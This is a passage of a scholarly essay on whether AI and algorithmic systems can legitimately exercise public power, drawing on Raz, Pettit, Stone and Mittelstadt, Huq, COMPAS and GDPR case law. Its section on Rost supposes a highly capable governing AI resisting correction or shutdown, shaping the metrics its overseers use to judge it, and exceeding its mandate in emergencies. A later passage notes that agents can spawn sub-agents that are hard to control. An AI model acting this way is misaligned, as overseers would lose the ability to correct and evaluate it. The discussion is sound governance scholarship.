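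A defender of Raz can point out that he did not think his conditions were always sufficient, and that people may have strong reasons to govern themselves. This is a reasonable way to reject Coercia, but it means accepting that accuracy alone does not make a ruler legitimate. It also explains less well what is right about Consentia. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority, and *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* concludes that Raz's test does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Consent has only a small role in his theory: it can make a government legitimate when it would otherwise fall just short. Democratic authorisation would have to do much more to justify the tax office's agent.

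### Knowing that the machine qualifies

Raz requires that people be able to find out whether an authority meets his conditions. They do not have to investigate, but if they did, a reasonable inquiry would have to give them the answer. The more is at stake, the more thorough a reasonable inquiry has to be. Placani doubts, for three reasons, that such an inquiry would always give them the answer.

One argument is that Raz's test may give people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate without giving them a reason to believe that it is, just as a scientist can work with a theory without thinking it true. This seems weak as it stands, because if meeting Raz's conditions is enough to make an authority legitimate, anyone who knows that an authority meets them knows that it is legitimate. But Raz says that other moral considerations sometimes count as well, so Leila could know that the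 agent met his conditions and still not know whether she had to obey it.

People may also be unable to compare the value of getting something right with the value of deciding it for themselves. Raz concedes that it may then be undetermined whether they are subject to the authority. People might well struggle with this comparison if an agent advised them whether to move a parent into a care home, though few would over the deduction for an evening course.

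Placani also complains that Raz never fully explains "right reason", the standard by which he judges authorities. Unless that standard is clear, nobody can tell whether following an authority brings people closer to it. Tax is again an easy case, because the statute supplies a standard that a tribunal can apply. It would be much harder to say what it means for an agent to be right 96% of the time about how parents should raise their children.

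Even in the easy case, if the office publishes only the average of 93.6%, Owen could reasonably but wrongly conclude that he ought to follow the agent. Placani, drawing on the philosopher Ulrike Heuer, holds that a false belief can explain or excuse what someone does but cannot justify it. Owen's belief would therefore excuse his mistakes, but the office would still have no authority over him.

Kirby finds Raz unclear on whether an authority binds only people who believe that it qualifies. If belief is required, obedience remains an exercise of people's own judgement, as Raz wanted, but the agent has no authority over anyone who distrusts it, however accurate it is. If belief is not required, the agent can have authority over people who see no reason to accept it.

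### Experts, guardians and benevolent masters

David Estlund, who objected to rule by experts whom the public cannot understand, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that whoever knows best what should happen has a right to make it happen. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, sees this distinction between knowledge and authority in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court let judges consult the score, with written warnings about its limitations, but did not let it determine the sentence.

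Estlund's point refutes the simple argument from accuracy. It is less decisive against Raz, who never held that knowledge is enough for authority. A defender of Raz could say that Leila's duty comes from her own reasons, and that the agent's knowledge matters only because it helps her act on them. This is a fair account of why she should listen, but it does not explain why the tax office may insist, which is what people usually mean by being the boss.

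The democratic theorist Robert Dahl criticised guardianship, the idea that a class of people with superior knowledge should govern. He thought guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone could have in practice, and that no group had ever shown the necessary competence. Rost observes that a sufficiently capable machine might have the required knowledge, so the case against guardians would have to rest on something other than human ignorance. The requirement of virtue would still apply to the machine and to the people who build and direct it.

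Raz's reply to Dahl is good but partial. An authority that covers only certain people and questions is very different from a guardian, and being excellent at income tax gives an agent no authority over schools. But Rost describes how a limited mandate can grow. Legislatures may hand over more subjects because the machine did well with the last one. The machine may exceed its powers in an emergency and have this approved afterwards because the emergency passed. The boundaries between subjects are also vague, so tax overlaps with benefits, and benefits with housing. Even if each extension passes Raz's test, together they could create a guardian that nobody had decided to appoint.

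Philip Pettit's objection would hold even if the guardian were wise and kind. For Pettit, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not anyone uses that power. The subjects of a benevolent master are unfree because they depend on the master's goodwill. If the tax office could empty Leila's bank account based on the agent's assessment and no one could stop it, the office would dominate her even if it never took more than she owed.

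A defender of Raz could count protection from unchecked power among the reasons that apply to Leila, and so conclude that the agent has a weaker claim to authority. But then a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh the loss of protection, and Pettit would reject that trade-off. The dispute matters less if Leila can appeal the agent's figure to a tribunal that can overturn it. Pettit mainly worries about the lack of control over those in power, and an office that others can overrule can use an accurate tool without dominating anyone.

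### When the ruler is far cleverer than the ruled

Rost asks what would happen to these theories if the difference in ability between rulers and ruled became extreme. He argues that they all assume the two have roughly similar mental abilities, a condition he calls cognitive comparability. Citizens must be able to follow a government's reasons in order to judge them, and to recognise an arbitrary decision in order to contest it. Even in Raz's theory, where people need not understand an authority's reasoning, they must be able to assess how well the authority performs.

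To test the idea, Rost imagines an artificial system far more capable than any human institution at most of the work of government. It has a limited mandate, human institutions can override or dissolve it, and it needs regular reauthorisation. He also assumes it tries to do its job. He assesses it on six dimensions and finds failures on four that no design would remove.

| Dimension | What goes wrong | Rost's verdict |
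|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens cannot judge reasons that no human mind can follow | Structural; needs new theory |
| Non-domination | The gap in ability itself gives the system power that people cannot control | Structural; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity (leaving decisions at the lowest level that can handle them) | The system can do almost everything better, so its mandate keeps growing | Structural; better design may help |
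| Institutional resilience | Everything depends on one system | Structural; better design may help |
| Accountability | Overseers cannot evaluate the system's answers or be sure that sanctions work | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | Nobody has shown how to guarantee it in a system able to resist | Depends on technical progress, though Rost regards this as open |

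His most useful observation is that these failures are connected. A central bank may explain its decisions badly and still have to answer to legislators who understand inflation and can replace its governor, so other checks make up for the weak one. But when nobody can evaluate what the ruler does, the checks fail together, because legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people being able to evaluate it.

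One could object that Rost's result follows from his definitions. He describes the system as something people cannot understand, then tests it by standards that require them to understand it. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same standards, which shows that the standards can be met but doesn't answer the objection about this case. His argument is better read as a claim about what follows if people cannot understand the system, and that condition may not hold. A machine can reach an answer in a way nobody can follow and still offer reasons that people can check, just as a taxpayer may be able to confirm a deduction she would never have found. Rost accepts that legitimacy would no longer need new theory if the machine's reasoning turned out to be only hidden from people, rather than beyond their understanding.

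### Whether a track record could replace understanding

Raz's theory seems to offer a way around the problem, because people can learn from experience that a guide is reliable without knowing how it works. Rost calls this the most promising route to legitimacy for a governing machine. The public already judges central banks partly this way, by comparing inflation with a published target.

The tax office would need someone other than the agent to establish the right answers. Inspectors could check a random sample of returns by hand, with tribunals settling disputes. A sample of 1,000 would measure the overall success rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. But only about 150 of those returns would come from self-employed people, so the margin for them would be more than 6 points either way. The inspectors might find a success rate of 80% for this group and be unable to tell whether the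 agent was doing harm. To learn whether it had authority over Owen, they would have to check many more returns like his.

The comparison with people's own judgement is harder to maintain. Rost warns that a powerful system changes the world in which people assess it, so they lose sight of how things would have gone without it. Even ordinary software in a tax office could have a similar effect. Once nearly everyone uses the agent, few people still work out their own tax, and others who know how to do it get out of practice. If people's success rate fell from 85% to 70% while the agent's fell from 96% to 90%, the agent would pass Raz's test by a wider margin than before, and its claim to obedience would be stronger because people had become worse at managing without it.

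Rost also worries that a very capable system could shape the measures people use to judge it. It might also understand better than its overseers whether those measures capture what people care about, in which case the overseers would need its help to assess it. This difficulty does not require a superintelligence. If the office dismissed its inspectors and had the agent check its own returns, a 99% success rate would measure only the agent's consistency.

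On Raz's account, a track record could replace understanding for income tax, provided that the tax office published results for each group and kept people who could check them. Criminal sentencing is different because people disagree about what a sentence is for, so inspectors have no agreed list of correct sentences to check a machine against. A perfect match with past sentences would show only that a program could reproduce past judges' decisions.

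## Who authorises a machine to use public power?

A sentencing program that matched every past decision would still need someone to authorise its use. In a democracy, an official's power normally comes through a chain of delegation. Voters elect a legislature, which passes a statute giving a task to a minister or an agency. The minister or agency head delegates parts of the task to officials, who apply the law to particular people. Officials answer to the minister, who answers to the legislature, which answers to the voters.

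American lawyers have argued about one link in this chain, Congress's delegation of power to agencies, almost since the first agencies appeared. The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, yet agencies also write binding rules. Courts allow this if Congress gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and they have accepted principles as loose as acting in the "public interest". The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 adds some protection by generally requiring agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain what they decided.

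### Rules, discretion and suppliers

Software can weaken the chain of authorisation when programmers turn law into code. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes a benefits system in Colorado that applied more than 900 rules without public notice or comment. It ended breast cancer patients' Medicaid (public health insurance) because of income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. It also broke Colorado law by refusing food stamps to people with drug convictions. Such errors usually come from inattention, but they have a wider effect than a caseworker's mistakes in her own cases, because a programmer who misreads a statute makes a new rule for the whole state.

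Automation also moves discretion, the freedom to judge an individual case, away from the staff who deal with people directly. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas interviewed disabled people who received Medicaid care at home, filled in a 286-question survey and set each person's weekly hours of care, up to 56. The state then replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm from InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition, and a software company put it into operation. The algorithm sorted people into tiers, where they stayed even if their needs changed, and it reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems".

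People still exercised judgement in Arkansas, but those people were now the system's designers, who chose which facts counted and how to group patients. The department had hired them, so the chain of authority was formally intact. But department officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked, so they could hardly supervise the designers' choices.

A designer may also decide how to trade one kind of error against another. Suppose a company sells courts a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, and the courts detain everyone who reaches a cut-off score. Suppose also that out of 1,000 defendants, 200 would reoffend if released.

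| Cut-off | Detained | Detained who would have reoffended | Detained who would not have | Released and reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 300 | 130 | 170 | 70 |
| 5 | 450 | 165 | 285 | 35 |

Lowering the cut-off from 7 to 5 stops another 35 people from reoffending but also locks up another 115 who would not have reoffended. Whether that is worth it is a political question. If the tool arrives with the cut-off set at 5 and nobody at the court reconsiders it, the company has made that decision for the public.

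The legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, whom Calo and Citron cite, call this "procurement as policy". An agency that changes its policy by buying software avoids the notice and comment that a new rule would need. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, counts the difficulty of overseeing purchased systems among the concerns that technologies before AI also raised. But US federal agencies had built 53% of their AI applications themselves, according to a 2020 study that Calo and Citron cite. Building in-house keeps the choices inside government, although an engineer may still be making decisions that a nurse used to make.

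### Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, ask what could entitle anyone to power of this kind. They think much of the writing on automated decisions avoids the question by asking whether a system is fair, accurate or efficient. As Estlund's expert/boss fallacy implies, those qualities don't give anyone a right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt consider three grounds that might.

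Consent is an attractive basis for authority because power that people have freely accepted seems to express their freedom rather than restrict it. But valid consent requires information and a reasonable alternative, and people subject to automated systems often have neither. They may not know that a system is in use. If they do, they need more than a technical explanation, including what data the system learned from and what the office using it does with the result. A defendant cannot choose another court. In other cases, every provider uses similar software, or the nearest one that doesn't is too far away. Poorer people have the fewest alternatives, so if consent were the standard, they would be the most likely to live under illegitimate systems.

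Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can justify the state's use of AI where little is at stake. A library could reasonably rely on it for a chatbot that renews books, if readers could also phone the desk. Consent can rarely justify more serious uses, because people usually can't get what the state is deciding about from anyone else.

Public reason, the second ground, comes from John Rawls. It requires the state to justify its power by reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. Binns proposed it as a standard for algorithms. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that Rawls meant it mainly for constitutional essentials, such as basic rights and the roles of the main institutions, because shared reasons can settle most questions only in that area. Shared reasons might rule out a risk score based on religion, but they cannot settle whether the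 cut-off should be 5 or 7, because reasonable people disagree about how much prison damages someone's health, family and chances of work, and about how to weigh that damage against public safety. Public reason could settle more questions where a system is important enough to form part of society's basic structure, or where the people subject to it already have a lot in common, as the members of a profession might.

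Democratic authorisation does not need agreement. Its purpose is to give people equal influence over the decision, so that those who lose the argument are not simply under someone else's control. Stone and Mittelstadt defend it against three doubts:

- Representatives have more influence than the people they represent. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that voters can limit this advantage by choosing between clear policies, removing representatives and contesting what they do.
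- The public lacks technical knowledge. They compare AI with insurance, where legislatures and regulators set capital requirements and ban discrimination, but insurers calculate the premiums.
- Rich people have more political influence than poor people. They accept this, and treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so an imperfect democracy can still confer some.

In the version of the paper published in 2025, Stone and Mittelstadt call this ground more promising and more broadly applicable than the other two. However, the insurance comparison leaves out the hardest part, because a cut-off is both a technical setting and a political choice. If a legislature leaves the cut-off to experts without at least deciding who may set it and within what limits, it hands over the power that needed authorising. Authorisation also does not make a system fair, as Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge. A majority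 can vote for software that makes life worse for a minority.

### Whether a new tool needs a new mandate

Courts could already detain defendants before they used risk scores, so it is not obvious that using a score needs separate authorisation. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that people may use powers that are already legitimate without new authorisation, but they argue that a new power relation requires it, and that such a relation arises whenever the parties or the power changes.

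Their example is COMPAS, the commercial risk score in the *Loomis* case. US courts have used it in sentencing and in decisions about detention before trial. They think its maker, Northpointe, gained an influence over people's liberty that had belonged to the state, and that judges' power also changed because judges could now rely on a calculation that was hard for anyone, including them, to examine.

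Of the three tests, COMPAS does poorly on consent because defendants cannot avoid the court that uses it, and public reason cannot settle which errors are more acceptable in the score. The remaining test, democratic authorisation, would require a legislature, or a regulator acting under its instructions, to decide whether courts may use such scores and what limits their makers must follow. In *Loomis*, judges rather than elected representatives set the limit that the score must not determine the sentence, and this limit restrains the company only if judges are willing to depart from the score.

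In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) denies that AI creates a demand for legitimation. As Stone and Mittelstadt present his argument, public bodies use AI inside systems that are already coercive, and AI does not make the coercion more pervasive. A defendant whom a judge may lawfully detain faces the same threat of detention whether or not the judge uses an algorithmic score. Himmelreich adds that wider public participation in decisions about AI would duplicate existing institutions and use up resources in ways that lead to injustice.

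Stone and Mittelstadt reply that what matters is who has power over whom, not the amount of coercion, and that a defendant who was subject only to a judge is now subject to a company as well. This is a good reply, but it applies to too many cases. Every new clerk or brand of speed camera also changes who has power over whom, yet nobody thinks that a legislature must vote on each of them.

A narrower test would be whether someone has acquired a choice that the law had left to an accountable official. A speed camera's manufacturer has not, because the law sets the limit and the camera only measures speed. Northpointe has acquired such a choice if it decides which scores count as "high risk" and courts treat that label as a reason to detain people. Its role would differ from that of an expert witness, who also influences courts without any vote, because a witness gives evidence in one case and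 faces questions about it, while a cut-off applies to every defendant the tool scores.

The practical disagreement is smaller than the theoretical one. Himmelreich argues against calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, and would rather make the administration itself more democratic. Stone and Mittelstadt also want to rely on existing legislatures and regulators, and they cite him in support.

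### Agencies that give up their expertise

Calo and Citron think automation can undermine an agency's existing authorisation. On the usual account, Congress delegates power because it cannot itself master railways, disease control and nuclear energy. Agencies can acquire the expertise, adjust to individual cases and respond when conditions change. An agency that hands decisions to a system it can neither understand nor adapt has given up the qualities that justified its power, and Congress could just as well hire the software company directly.

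This objection goes beyond unfair procedure. Even if Arkansas had offered every patient a hearing, its officials could not have said why the algorithm had cut anyone's care. Calo and Citron also distinguish software from ordinary outsourcing. A human contractor may be harder to supervise than a civil servant, but can still know the subject, use discretion and give reasons.

Calo and Citron acknowledge that their evidence has limits. It comes largely from lawsuits, so it may show automation at its worst, though it may equally omit failures that nobody had a lawyer to challenge. Most of the cases also involve state agencies, while the theory concerns Congress and federal agencies. The argument applies only to automation without expertise. An agency whose staff understood its system and could change it would keep the qualities that justify its power. Calo and Citron accept that this is possible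 but doubt it will happen often.

They do not want to abolish agencies or ban software. They blame much of the bad automation on legislatures that underfund agencies, and think that removing agencies' powers would harm the people who depend on those agencies. They want agencies to adopt technology only where it adds to expertise and responsiveness, for example to model a policy's effects before adopting it. They also mention a system in Charlotte, North Carolina, that helped the police department identify officers at risk of misconduct.

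Stone and Mittelstadt object that expertise concerns how an agency uses power and cannot explain why the agency should have it. If ignorance were the only problem in Arkansas, a better-trained department would automatically have the right to decide. This objection is correct, but it overlooks that a delegation of power can depend on expertise. If a legislature gives an agency power on the understanding that experts will use it, an agency without experts is acting outside the grant. Stone and Mittelstadt themselves say that a grant can require its holder to act in a certain way, and that breaking such a condition makes the use of power illegitimate. The Arkansas department's lack of expertise could therefore undermine its claim to power.

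### The case that existing law is enough

In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that American administrative law can accommodate machine learning without much difficulty. Their argument relies on the objective function, the mathematical statement of what an algorithm should maximise. They reason that if courts accept "the public interest" as an intelligible principle, they should also accept a goal defined precisely enough for a computer.

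The US Supreme Court has been hostile to delegation of lawmaking to private parties, but Coglianese and Lehr think its objection does not apply to algorithms, because an algorithm is designed to meet goals that officials specify and has no interests of its own. Officials also keep control, since they can reject its results, alter it or switch it off. They therefore see an algorithm as more like a measuring instrument than a private party. An official who uses a thermometer to decide how to store fish has not delegated power to the thermometer. Similarly, a court let the Federal Communications Commission use a private company's audience measurements in its rules on who may own radio stations, because the commission still made the decision.

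Individual cases also raise a separate issue, due process, which is the constitutional right to fair procedure. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrongful decision and the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. Machine learning can cut costs by avoiding hearings, so Coglianese and Lehr expect cases to depend on error rates. Courts have accepted rates of 3.3% and 4.4%, but have treated rates of about 50% as a substantial risk. By that measure, the error rate of HMRC's enquiries was very high, since 59% of them concerned eligible claimants. Coglianese and Lehr also concede that an earlier ruling, *Goldberg v. Kelly*, may still entitle welfare recipients to appear before the official who decides.

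They think agencies can know an algorithm's error rate in advance by testing it on past cases, as long as those cases resemble the ones it will handle. That condition is easy to miss. The designers of the imaginary tax agent tested it mainly on wages, so it would have had a low error rate in those tests and still have failed Owen the plumber.

Calo and Citron answer that Coglianese and Lehr confuse a legal test with the reasons for having it. Courts ask for an intelligible principle because they expect a knowledgeable official to apply it with judgement, and giving a program a number to maximise is very different. The thermometer only measures how warm the fish is, and somebody else has to decide how warm is safe, but a risk score with a built-in cut-off both measures the risk and decides how much is acceptable.

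Coglianese and Lehr have the stronger legal argument, at least where their own conditions hold and authorised officials set the objective and can overrule the result. Arkansas did not meet those conditions in any useful sense. But the legal test is so lenient that hardly any delegation fails it, so passing it is little evidence of moral legitimacy. They write in *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, a summary of their case in The Regulatory Review, that an agency can justify a rule by showing that it optimises a well-constructed objective. That may satisfy a judge, but it doesn't show that the public ever had a say in the objective.

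### Agents with open-ended instructions

The systems that Coglianese and Lehr had in mind could only make rules by choosing among options that people supplied. Language models can draft the options as well, and an agent built on one can also decide which steps to take.

Suppose HMRC told an agent to reduce fraud and error in Child Benefit. Parliament would probably endorse that clear purpose, but the instruction does not specify how many eligible families may lose their money for each fraudulent claim stopped, or whether the agent should write to parents before suspending payments. The agent could also drop a safeguard like HMRC's payroll check to work faster, without even a workshop of officials having made that decision.

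Coglianese has become more cautious about such systems. In *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, published in The Regulatory Review, he points out that general-purpose models can produce answers that are confident but wrong, or that match what users want to hear, while the law requires agencies to weigh alternatives with real expertise.

Timcke (2025) warns that human approval may be a weak safeguard, because people who receive many requests in quick succession get used to approving them. He also notes that agents may create further agents that are harder to control, and that there can be a gap in responsibility between the developer of a model and the body that deploys it. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, propose a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must remain answerable, however capable the machine becomes. They argue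 that governing includes answering for what one does, so better output from the machine would not remove the need for human accountability.

A statute for such an agent would therefore have to do more than name a goal. At a minimum it would need to settle:

- what the agent is for and whom it may deal with;
- which steps it may take alone, which it may only propose, and which belong to an official, such as stopping a payment or imposing a penalty;
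- who decides the acceptable balance between kinds of error, and within what limits;
- which records it may search and whether it may pass work to other agents;
- which changes the supplier may make without approval, since a new version of the model could treat everyone differently overnight;
- who can stop the agent, reverse what it has done and answer for it.

A legislature could not write all this detail into an act, and any detail it did include would soon be out of date. It could set the purpose, the penalties and the reserved decisions itself, and require a minister to publish the error limits and seek its approval when they change. The legislature would then still authorise the political choices, without having to decide how the software is configured.

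In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) propose letting bodies such as tribal governments and tenant councils accept or refuse algorithmic tools in their own areas, and giving individuals a right to resist systems that intrude on conscience. This would give influence to people whom a national majority might ignore. Local choice would be awkward for a national benefit, though, because two families in the same position could be treated differently depending on what their local body had decided.

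### What recent systems rest on

Legislatures can pass laws for specific uses of AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq give the example of American airports, where the law requires the security agency to use body scanners trained to select passengers for further screening. HMRC's travel-data scheme relied instead on general powers. Those powers made the scheme lawful, but Parliament had not considered whether staff should suspend payments to thousands of families based on airline records.

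The recent American projects also appear to rest on general powers and a push from the White House. Last year DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) reports that the Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, which officials apparently thought could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department also uses an agentic system to sort public comments on proposed rules, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative system to judge whether each comment supports a rule, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal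 Risks for Federal Agencies*.

Sorting comments is easier to defend than drafting rules. Coglianese told a panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort them by hand (Government Executive, 2026). Software that does the same job takes over little judgement, provided that officials still read the arguments. Drafting a rule takes more judgement, because the drafter makes much of the policy by choosing the wording and by considering and rejecting alternatives. A secretary who signs Gemini's draft has formally made the decision, so the chain of authority looks complete. But Congress gave the department its rulemaking power so that people who understood transport would use it, and the secretary's signature does not show that such people made the choices in the draft.

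Chatbots come closest to being authorised by procurement alone. A department generally needs no special power to answer questions from the public, so it can introduce a chatbot by signing a contract. Stone and Mittelstadt think Britain's trial of GOV.UK Chat, which used OpenAI's technology to answer questions about government services, gave the company a concerning and perhaps illegitimate power over people's dealings with the state. That seems too strong for a trial the government could end at any time. It would be a fairer description of a service that had replaced the telephone lines and that no other supplier could take over.

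## Does it matter whether officials are human?

Even if a legislature authorised an agent to run Child Benefit and fixed every limit on what it does, claimants could still complain that no person had considered their case. This complaint predates machine learning. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a French law of 1978 barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. Many people also tell pollsters that they want a human involved, but that preference alone doesn't establish a right to one.

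### Judgement by someone who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend human judges on the democratic ground that those who judge should themselves be exposed to judgement, under the same procedures and with the same consequences. They call this role-reversibility. A juror who convicts someone this year could be a defendant next year, so she decides with the thought "there but for the grace of god". They think this makes a verdict a form of self-rule. A machine cannot take part in self-rule, however good its verdicts are, because it has no liberty to lose, though they would accept robot judges once the legal system has robot defendants.

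Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A program could contain a rule that shortens sentences for parents of young children, but a parent who benefits from it would be getting what the rule entitles her to, while mercy, as people usually understand it, means demanding less than the rules allow.

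This account fits juries much better than it fits most officials. A tax inspector pays tax, and a Child Benefit clerk may have children, but someone who decides asylum claims will almost certainly never make one. If legitimate judgement always required role-reversibility, much of what human officials now decide would be illegitimate.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) argues that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that a state with AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. Restraint is presumably one of them. If a fraud detector searched ministers' travel records along with everyone else's, the people who set its limits would have a reason to set them carefully. It is harder to see what could replace a juror's sympathy for a defendant. Role-reversibility is therefore a fairly strong reason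 to keep people in charge of criminal verdicts, but a weak reason to have them calculate tax.

A simpler demand is that somebody must explain a decision and take the blame if it is wrong. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that software cannot be accountable in this way because nobody can guarantee that a digital system minds punishment or even remains the same system over time. That seems right, but it shows only that some person must answer for what the software does, not that a person must make each decision. HMRC said that a member of staff made every decision to suspend Child Benefit, yet Maria could find nobody to answer for the decision to suspend hers. The official who answered in public was the head of the department, who is unlikely to have seen her file.

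### A right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers whether people have a right to a human decision whenever the state gives them a benefit or coerces them. He examines four possible grounds for it and finds that none supports a general right:

- Human decisions might be more accurate. Huq thinks this is true only of some tasks, and that machines often make fewer errors overall.
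- People have an interest in taking part in decisions about themselves. But a defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm.
- Machines may fail to give reasons or to consider people individually. But police officers often stop people in the street without giving reasons, and the US Supreme Court gives none when it declines to hear a case.
- Machine decisions might harm society more widely, for instance by shifting power. Huq does not think this justifies a general right either.

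Human involvement can also be humiliating. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese quotes Huq's description of a hearing at which a powerful stranger quickly ranks a claimant, airs her faults and perhaps dislikes her. Huq suggests that in many cases an impersonal machine may protect a claimant's dignity better. This is a good reason not to assume that people always feel more respected by people, but claimants will differ, which supports giving them a choice. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights similarly called for letting people opt out of automated systems "where appropriate".

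Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". If a risk score is calibrated in the usual sense, about 70% of people who score 70% go on to do what it predicts. Huq's standard also includes due process, privacy and equality. He would keep machines out of decisions that require ethical judgement, or for which there is nothing suitable to predict. This exception also covers the choice of a cut-off score for detention.

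One of Huq's examples favors machine decisions and another favors human ones. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes, after residents pressed for human decisions. Those decisions found defective pipes at a far lower rate. In Arkansas, Catherine Taylor was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it.

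A better model would have been the right remedy in Flint, where the model assessed pipes, but it is only part of the remedy for Taylor, whose character was being judged and whose home was at stake. Even a well-calibrated system makes mistakes, and the people it misjudges need a reviewer who can consider facts the designers never thought to record. The reviewer doesn't have to make the original decision, but must be able to reverse it.

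Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that bad human decisions do not show that machines would decide better, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that the comparison leaves out. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) agrees with Huq that the right has neither secured accurate decisions nor protected dignity. But he concludes that the law should find other ways to support human agency, and that putting a person in the loop is not enough.

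### When a score is already a decision

The best-known version of the right is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The loss of a social benefit is one such effect. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

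For public bodies, the exception for decisions authorised by law matters most. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud and tax evasion as areas where a law might allow automated decisions. A parliament can therefore permit an agency to decide cases by machine if the law also protects people's rights and interests. When the state makes the decision, Article 22 mainly requires democratic authorisation and safeguards, rather than a human decision-maker. It also has little effect on policing, because the GDPR does not apply to criminal investigations.

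The future of the general ban on significant automated decisions is uncertain. Britain replaced its version in February 2026 and now allows such decisions with safeguards, unless they involve especially sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The European Commission proposed loosening the EU's rule in November 2025, and AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that this would abandon the ban. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) instead sets out a compromise that keeps the ban and its limited exceptions. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

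The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an office could escape the rule by having someone sign each result. European data protection authorities tried to close it in 2017 by saying that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". The Court of Justice addressed a related loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency.

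A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it had used and how it weighted them. It also said that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that, on that account, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

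The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The law firm Bristows writes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition, so people are protected without having to invoke it.

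SCHUFA concerned a loan, but its reasoning also helps in judging public bodies. Suppose Anna's job office buys its unemployment score from a company and sends nearly everyone who scores above 65% on a course. An official's name on the letter is then weak evidence of who decided. It is harder to judge who decided when officials sometimes depart from the score, and doing so requires knowing how people use algorithmic advice.

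### How officials use algorithmic advice

Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, ran three survey experiments with 1,019 Americans who had worked in law enforcement or the law. About 42% were lawyers or law students, 31% had been paralegals and 29% had worked in law enforcement. Fewer than 3% were judges.

In an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, participants read short profiles of real defendants from Florida and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers told them, at random, that this estimate came from a survey of people like themselves, an experienced judge or an algorithm, but the figures were the same whichever source was named. They measured how far each participant moved towards the advice. Someone who began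 at 40%, saw advice of 60% and settled on 50% had given the advice a weight of one half.

Most participants (79%) gave more weight to their own estimate than to the advice. They gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12% more than the survey. The difference between the algorithm and the judge is not very robust, because it was too small to be statistically significant on a simpler measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice.

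Participants' comments about algorithms poorly predicted how far they followed the algorithm's advice. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but then changed their answer to match the algorithm's figure. Another wrote that "Algorithms are good" but ignored the advice completely.

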